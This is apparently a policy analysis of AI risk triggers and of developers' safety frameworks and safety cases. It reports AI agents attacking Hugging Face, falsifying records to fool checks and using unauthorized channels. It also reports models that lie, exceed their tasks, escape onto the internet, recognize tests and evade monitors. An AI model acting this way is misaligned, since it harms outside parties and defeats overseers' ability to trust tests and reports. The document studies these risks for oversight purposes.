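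At least 7 percent of the agents whose records the investigators read had also falsified part of those records, though only in small trials. The agents did this to fool a check on how they had obtained the hidden data, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He may well be right, but he runs a rival company, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the breach. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. By then most of them had already stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why.

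Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. In September, he wrote that he feared such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, using a network of hijacked computers and perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A more reassuring interpretation is that the conditions were unusual. Many of the tasks were impossible, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the agents shared software that let them see one another's activity. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A company can correct each of these conditions. ARY News reported that Altman said OpenAI had paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its agents.

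The order of events counts against this interpretation, because OpenAI tried a repair before the attack and it failed within days. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. On July 4, they caused an outage that led OpenAI to pause some of its tests, close the security hole it had found and erase the messages. On July 7, OpenAI approved a restart. The next day, agents set up new message boards, and by July 11 hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face. Researchers doubt that tighter security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

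That failure still doesn't establish Amodei's conclusion. OpenAI's repair limited what the agents could reach but did not change their willingness to attack. Better training might make later models less willing, in which case danger would not grow in proportion to ability. Researchers could test this by putting newer models in the same conditions, including the impossible tasks, on a properly sealed network. If the models stopped and reported that the task was impossible, without realizing it was a test, that would strongly support the reassuring interpretation.

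The evidence also has a weakness. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They suspect that it made some of the behavior look more innocent than it was, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

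The incident is a good trigger in some respects, because it bears directly on whether developers can judge their systems to be safe and it came before any catastrophe. But none of the main proposals that predate it named such an event as a trigger, so opponents and developers could each interpret it afterwards as they liked. A repeat would be a better trigger. For example, opponents could announce now that they will strengthen their position if a developer reports fixing the problem and its agents then attack an outside organization again.

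The July incident justifies opposing only the running of large numbers of capable agents without reliable isolation. A ban on releasing the research model would not have prevented the attack, since the model was never on sale. Repeated attacks at several companies, after each had tried to change its models' behavior and not just its security, would suggest that nobody knows how to train capable agents that respect limits. That would be a reason to oppose building more capable agents at all.

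### Help with biological weapons

AI could also cause mass death by helping people who want to cause it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this danger. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet, and neither group had a teacher.

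| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant. The top row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and the difference there was four people out of 77 against five out of 76. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

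So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

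The trial is a good example of how to test for a trigger. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI. But the results appeared about six months after the trial ended, and developers have since released much more capable models. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026. It was also not designed to measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

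Developers' judgements against their own thresholds provide more recent evidence. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help them make new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. These judgements do not conflict with the trial, because they concern newer models and thresholds that are not limited to novices. But Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, so its conclusions also need outside confirmation.

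Evidence that a model substantially helps people make such weapons would usually justify opposing only its release, or its release without safeguards. The danger comes from users, and a developer can filter their questions or restrict some abilities to vetted researchers. The case against letting people download a model is stronger, because they can remove its filters and the developer cannot take it back. Opposition would have to extend to building the model if developers could not keep thieves from copying it, or if their filters kept failing.

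### Too few warnings, or too many

A serious objection to relying on triggers is that a clear warning may never come. A model that could cause a catastrophe might also be able to hide its intentions, and abilities can jump between one model and the next. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the company's tests would catch such a jump in advance.

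A warning may also come too late to be useful. Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous and a government needs a year to respond. Since time horizons grow about tenfold a year, the trigger would have to be four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that by the end of 2025, with a time horizon of about five hours. Most people would have thought it premature to halt development then, and they might have been right. An earlier trigger leaves more time to respond but causes more false alarms.

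Even people who follow the measurements closely have trouble interpreting them in time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the plausible range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether it had passed 24. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

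A rough calculation shows how much this objection matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, a clear warning would come first in 80 percent of cases, and people would respond in time to half of the warnings. Waiting for a warning would then prevent 40 percent of catastrophes and leave a risk of 3 percent. Someone who finds 3 percent unacceptable should support prohibiting building until someone has shown that it is safe, rather than wait for a trigger. The objection is therefore a reason to change the default, but triggers can still help people who keep the permissive one. Of these numbers, the chance that people respond in time is the easiest to improve. OpenAI had signs of trouble before the July attack, including an outage, and restarted its tests within days.

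The opposite objection is that opponents can turn any alarming story into a trigger. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies run so many agents that even very rare behavior will turn up somewhere. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a million runs will produce about a hundred bad ones. Opponents who strengthen their opposition after each bad run are reacting mostly to how much people use AI.

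METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Both opponents and developers could then calculate the number of incidents per run and see whether the rate was rising.

An opponent who treats incidents as evidence of danger also has to treat their absence as evidence of safety. Suppose a serious incident has a 90 percent chance in a given year if AI development is on a dangerous course, and a 60 percent chance if it is not, because ordinary mistakes cause incidents too. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident of danger should be 60 percent confident after a year with an incident and 20 percent confident after a year without one. A year without an incident would therefore be the stronger evidence, as long as somebody was looking for incidents and free to report them.

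A repeat of the Hugging Face attack after a serious attempt to retrain the models would be more informative than another isolated incident. If a repeat had a 50 percent chance of happening on a dangerous course and a 10 percent chance otherwise, seeing one would raise the probability that we are on a dangerous course from 50 percent to 83 percent.

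## What developers have promised to do at set thresholds

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published frameworks in which they promise, roughly, that if a system can do X, they will not continue without safeguard Y. Someone who would let developers continue until there is evidence of danger has good reason to want the companies to keep these promises, because they would then halt after a dangerous finding without anyone having to pass a law.

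### How an if-then promise works

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay. A developer starts from a harm it wants to prevent, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. It works out which ability would make that harm possible and tests often enough to detect that ability before the model becomes dangerous. It also decides which safeguards would make a model with that ability acceptable, such as filters that block dangerous questions and security that stops thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards are not ready when the ability appears, the developer delays the model until they are.

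People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a promise to delay if a model reaches a set threshold before safeguards are ready. Someone who thinks models will never help novices make weapons expects the promise never to cause a delay, while someone who thinks they will do so next year expects a halt next year. But this works only if the developer really will delay. Otherwise, it has promised only to try to build safeguards.

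Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first.

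The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | Required response | Who decides | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress | Closer monitoring, security research, alignment tests and outside review | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No promise to delay, except in two cases |
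| OpenAI, 2025 | A model meaningfully helps novices make known biological weapons | Sufficient safeguards before release; at a higher threshold, during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | May relax its requirements, if it says so publicly |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model substantially helps people with modest resources cause mass casualties | A safety case before general release, and security against theft | Internal governance bodies | May not follow the framework |

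A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Under all three frameworks, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the argument is good enough.

### Did Anthropic weaken its promise to pause?

Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, the recommendation is much stricter than the plan. Under the recommendation, developers would need a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

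Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

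Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most dangerous case and the one where a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race.

So the revision weakened the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defends the change, noting that the company could always revise its policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, people who thought Anthropic had bound itself were mistaken.

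That is a fair reading of the old text, but the change still matters because Anthropic would previously have had to rewrite its promise in public before continuing without the required safeguards. Now the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can instead approve a report explaining why the benefits justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it too. The trust may not be much of an obstacle, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

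Anthropic had also changed its thresholds before. In 2023 it planned to require stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, would not require those safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

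Anthropic gave a sensible reason each time. For the last change, it argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's filters than from an employee stealing the model. It has also made parts of the policy stricter, for example by adding the threshold for automated research in 2024. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was about to become burdensome.

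### What happened when models reached the thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower weapons threshold, which covers models that could give significant help with weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For such a model, Anthropic's policy requires filters, continual searches for ways around them, restricted access for users exempt from them, and security against theft, but it does not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

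Anthropic had put safeguards of this kind in place for Claude Opus 4 more than a year earlier, so it could release Opus 5.5 without stopping to build them. If-then promises are supposed to work this way, with developers preparing safeguards before they need them. But the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the safeguards did not exist. It also does not show that the safeguards are always running. Anthropic's contractors held millions of conversations with the filters switched off.

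The threshold for automated research was a harder test. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes, or expects, a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. That would mean making two years' progress in one, so if computation and better methods normally improve training ninefold in a year, they would improve it 81-fold.

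In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out having reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress, and that steady progress need not be self-reinforcing. However, under this rule AI could take over most of the company's research without the threshold being met.

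*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

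Anthropic deserves some credit for this. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, so it could have waited for a model that clearly did. Counting expected progress also makes sense because by the time test results show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

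In response, Anthropic began "evaluating the implications". Its policy requires the monitoring, research and reporting in the table, but not a halt. Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause less than nine months before it met the threshold at which that promise would have mattered most.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Such behavior is most dangerous when a model works alone, and OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help.

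Cancelling a release costs money, so this is better evidence of good faith than another published policy would be. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went only a short time without a new flagship. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself. And cancelling a release does not stop a company from using a model internally or training the next one. OpenAI did delay some training that September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI held back its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and onto the internet.

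### Amodei's case for pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI development should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what large groups of agents might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies use the time for alignment research. He wants companies to accept embedded evaluators. He also wants democratic governments to help the industry agree on common limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

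Amodei is not asking for a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

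1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government testers or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
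5. Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second and fifth principles would turn the if-then promise into a law that someone other than the developer could enforce. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

The fourth principle is the "speed limit". Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, which it may lengthen. During that period, its staff can use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable.

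Waiting two weeks to use a new model makes little difference at present, because researchers can keep using the previous one. In METR's pilot experiment, people with a newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one. If that were true of all research at a company, work that takes 14 days with the older model would take about eight with the newer one, so the wait would set the company back about six days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back 27 to 40 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since the experiment covered a single task that was easy to measure.

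The wait would matter more if models could build their successors without human help, which Amodei thinks could happen soon. A 14-day wait would then allow up to 26 generations of models a year, while a 60- to 90-day wait would allow up to four to six. At 26 a year, outside evaluators would have little chance of checking each generation before the next arrived.

Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to at least January. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". It is fairly long in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei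 said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

These steps count against some earlier doubts. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the suggestion was not "a genuine call to slow down". In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company would not pace itself alone. A month later it did pace itself alone, though modestly. But Mowshowitz also found that in the filing Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. That gives the company a strong reason to keep any limit on its own pace brief, and Parekh notes that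 Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei's second essay also gives a condition for ending frontier development. He rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

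Amodei does not say what evidence would change his mind. The best guide is probably Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which divides the case for safety into several claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If outside evaluators discovered that a model had been working against its developers for months and that every audit had missed it, that would refute the claim for that model. Anthropic could still reply that it had learned how to train the next one better.

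The same failure in several generations of models, after Anthropic and other companies had each tried different ways to prevent it, would be stronger evidence. So could a demonstration that models recognize safety tests so reliably that no available test can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Even then, Anthropic could hope that somebody would invent a better test.

The condition is flawed because it depends on whether AI can ever be built safely, while a conditional opponent asks whether companies can do it now, with the methods and time they have. If researchers needed 20 years to learn how, Amodei's belief would be true, but building superintelligence next year could still be reckless.

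Amodei's view of risk makes the condition even harder to meet. He writes that the danger depends heavily on the choices people make, and that good choices can make it "very small". Anyone who holds this view can blame each failure on a bad choice and still believe that a more careful company would have succeeded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view without arguing for it, and suggests that he has to assert it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and setting an example that raises its standards. Mowshowitz considers those standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that the strategy also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence.

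Mowshowitz's remark about motive does not show that Amodei is wrong. As Mowshowitz accepts, safeguards prevent many of the harms today's models could cause. But Amodei's position lacks an argument that careful work will also be enough for systems that can outwit the people doing it.

The promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which warns that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic could use the same argument to justify continuing even after it decided that AI could not be built safely. Perhaps it would stop anyway, because it would not want to build the dangerous system itself.

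### Can a developer bind itself?

A developer can make a promise that would be damaging to break. Employees may leave, customers may lose trust, and journalists can compare each new version of a policy with the last. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of particular safety practices, so dropping them would hurt the company. These pressures work best when outsiders can see that the company has broken its promise, which they can't if the company defines the threshold, runs the tests and redacts the results.

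These promises also seem to have only a limited effect. Developers have applied safeguards they had already built, cancelled a model shortly before releasing another and put off a training run by six weeks. None of the three developers has given up frontier development because it lacked a safeguard, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before it could require the company to do so. An opponent should therefore expect a self-imposed trigger to produce better safeguards and short delays, but it doesn't give them good reason to expect a long halt.

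Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to agree that voluntary promises are not enough, since he wants outside testers to have the legal power to block training. Anthropic, acting alone, waits 14 days. Amodei would require every developer to wait between four and six times as long, which shows roughly how much difference a law could make.

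## Findings that should lift opposition

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince it. Conditional opponents, in turn, should tell developers what would persuade them to let development resume. The main candidates are proof of safety, a safety case that independent reviewers accept, broad scientific consensus, and public consent.

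### Proof of safety

PauseAI wants development to resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". Taken literally, "provably safe" requires a mathematical description of the system, a precise statement of what the system must never do, and a proof that it never does it.

Engineers have proved that some small programs do what their specifications require. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe, so an attacker may still get into the computer by exploiting a fault in the chip.

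A frontier model is far larger, but the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to define harm to people precisely enough to prove that a general system will never cause it. An accurate answer about a poison might help a doctor or a murderer, and the difference between them lies outside the model. Better mathematics, including mathematics done by AI, could help us find a proof faster, but we still wouldn't know what to prove. Literal proof is therefore further off than any of the other conditions, and good behavior in tests doesn't bring it closer.

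Proof could still settle smaller questions with precise answers, such as whether programs on one computer can reach another through a given piece of software. A proof that they can't would have been useful to OpenAI in July because it would have shown that the agents were confined, though not that they were harmless.

PauseAI also describes its goal as a pause "until we can prove AI can be built safely". In ordinary speech, to prove something is to show it with strong evidence, which is the purpose of a safety case.

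### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a harm, lists the ways it could happen, and makes claims that together rule them out or show that they are very unlikely. Each claim needs its own evidence. The closest published examples for frontier AI are Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these, was a practice run. It put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

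In its August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Four are about the models' dispositions: known misalignment should cause little harm; severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice; hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should cause little harm; and there is little risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a model to misbehave. Two are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks are likely to stop catastrophic harm from known or situational misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to stop it from the hidden, pervasive kind. The last is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

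A simplified version of the argument shows how its claims support one another. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of having strong covert abilities and a 3 percent chance of severe hidden misalignment, and the safeguards have a 40 percent chance of failing. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.24 percent. But a model that is good at acting covertly would also be better at hiding its misalignment and getting past safeguards. If such a model has a 10 percent chance of hidden misalignment and the safeguards fail against it 80 percent of the time, the chance of all three is 1.6 percent, even if the averages across all models are 3 and 40 percent. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the claims could fail together, as well as whether each is plausible.

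The arguments for a single claim can also share a weakness. Anthropic bases its judgment that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Together, these could make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But if models have learned to behave well whenever people test them, that would undermine both the latest tests and much of the reassuring experience with earlier models.

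### What the reviewers accepted

For today's models, Anthropic has come fairly close to meeting this condition. In March, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognized them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

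METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its May review of the risks from automated research, METR similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of what people had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

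Using a few weeks without incidents after release as evidence of safety is reasonable for a model like Opus 4.6. No one could use the same evidence to decide whether to build a superintelligence, because it can support a safety case only if the system was safe enough to release in the first place.

Another temporary support for the safety case is models' unreliability at complex tasks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relied partly on this to argue that the model could not undermine its own alignment tests. Developers lose that argument as their models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's later report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of automated research were also no longer informative, because models scored too well on them. The case for safety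 has therefore weakened as models have improved, though Anthropic still considers the risk low.

Current methods best support the claims about safeguards, since testers can attack a filter or monitor and count how often it fails. They support claims about a system's abilities until the tests become too easy for it. They are weakest on hidden misalignment, which matters most for a system that people could not stop.

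An opponent who adopts this condition should also specify the terms on which reviewers work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on that report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR later had much better access. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, so a condition could require several teams to accept the same case.

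The condition also needs a risk threshold. One candidate is 0.024 percent, the break-even point for a year's delay when deaths caused count ten times as much as deaths allowed. Reviewers would then have to accept, before anyone built the system, that its risk was below this threshold.

### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

Testing alone could not show this. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, when no trial fails, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A model that failed 0.1 percent of the time and did a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

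Most failures are harmless, but the bound applies to catastrophic ones too. Suppose a superintelligence does a million tasks where failure would be catastrophic. To keep the total risk below 0.024 percent, it could fail at no more than about one task in four billion. Testers would need roughly 12.5 billion trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one of the larger published tests. In a simulation, Astra carried out the next step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given earlier models. OpenAI's monitor found no actions in the most severe category, those that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, this shows only that the rate of such actions is probably below one in 18,000. In the next most severe category, which includes disabling monitoring systems, the monitor flagged 34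 tasks, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. If 3,000 trials are small variations on 30 situations, and a model that behaves well in one variation of a situation behaves well in all the others, testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to almost 10 percent.

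Aircraft engineers also have to assess failures that are too rare to measure by testing. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test a new airliner for that long, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts they understand. AI researchers do not yet understand the parts of a model well enough to do this.

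### Models that recognize tests

A larger problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it always behaves well in tests it recognizes, only the tests it fails to recognize are informative.

| Share of 3,000 clean trials that the model recognizes | Informative trials | 95% upper bound on failures outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
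| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | None |

If a model recognizes half the tests, the results are surprisingly little weakened as evidence, provided that the other half resemble real use. But testers do not know what share of the tests a model recognizes. They usually estimate it by reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, and a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

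Even the rates at which models mention possible tests in their written reasoning have been rising. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's scenarios, which were designed to provoke deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort, and 50.6 percent for Astra at maximum effort. Astra behaved well in most of these scenarios. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognized so many tests and Apollo had only three days.

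Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. It reports that Mythos 5 recognizes tests at significant rates, that this recognition is "not always verbalized", and that the smaller Sonnet 5 writes about being tested much more often than earlier models did. In another study, Anthropic's researchers chose runs in which a model never mentioned a test, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

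None of this proves that the good behavior comes from recognizing tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor, Sol. This is good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but not that it is safe.

The most relevant experiment re-created the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the hidden data in a system outside the task. Sol attacked that system in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But in a similar simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

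The institute could not say how worrying this was, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. A model that attacks only fake targets is less dangerous than the result suggests, so a test that the model recognizes can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. However, models from other companies have acted against real targets after wrongly describing a real environment as simulated.

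Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. OpenAI measured realism by showing a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, and a perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time. That is impressive for coding, where OpenAI has plenty of real records to imitate, but testers have no records of a superintelligence at work to imitate.

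### Looking inside the model

If researchers could inspect a model's reasons directly, it would matter less whether the model recognized a test. The simplest way is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning than Sol could. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in these monitors if the next generations of models continue the trend.

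Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could eventually replace written reasoning. Anthropic has already used it to show that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, the model represented those actions internally as transgressive. This suggests that it was not simply making a mistake.

But researchers made that finding by examining misbehavior they had already seen. A safety case needs evidence that a model which appears well behaved has nothing dangerous hidden inside. A doctor who can recognize a tumor on a scan can't declare a patient healthy unless the scan covers the whole body and would show every kind of tumor. In a good test of interpretability, one team would hide different kinds of misalignment in some models but not others, and another team would try to identify which models were which. Repeated success with capable models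 and forms of misalignment the second team had never seen would support the weakest part of the safety case.

### How quickly could researchers close the gap?

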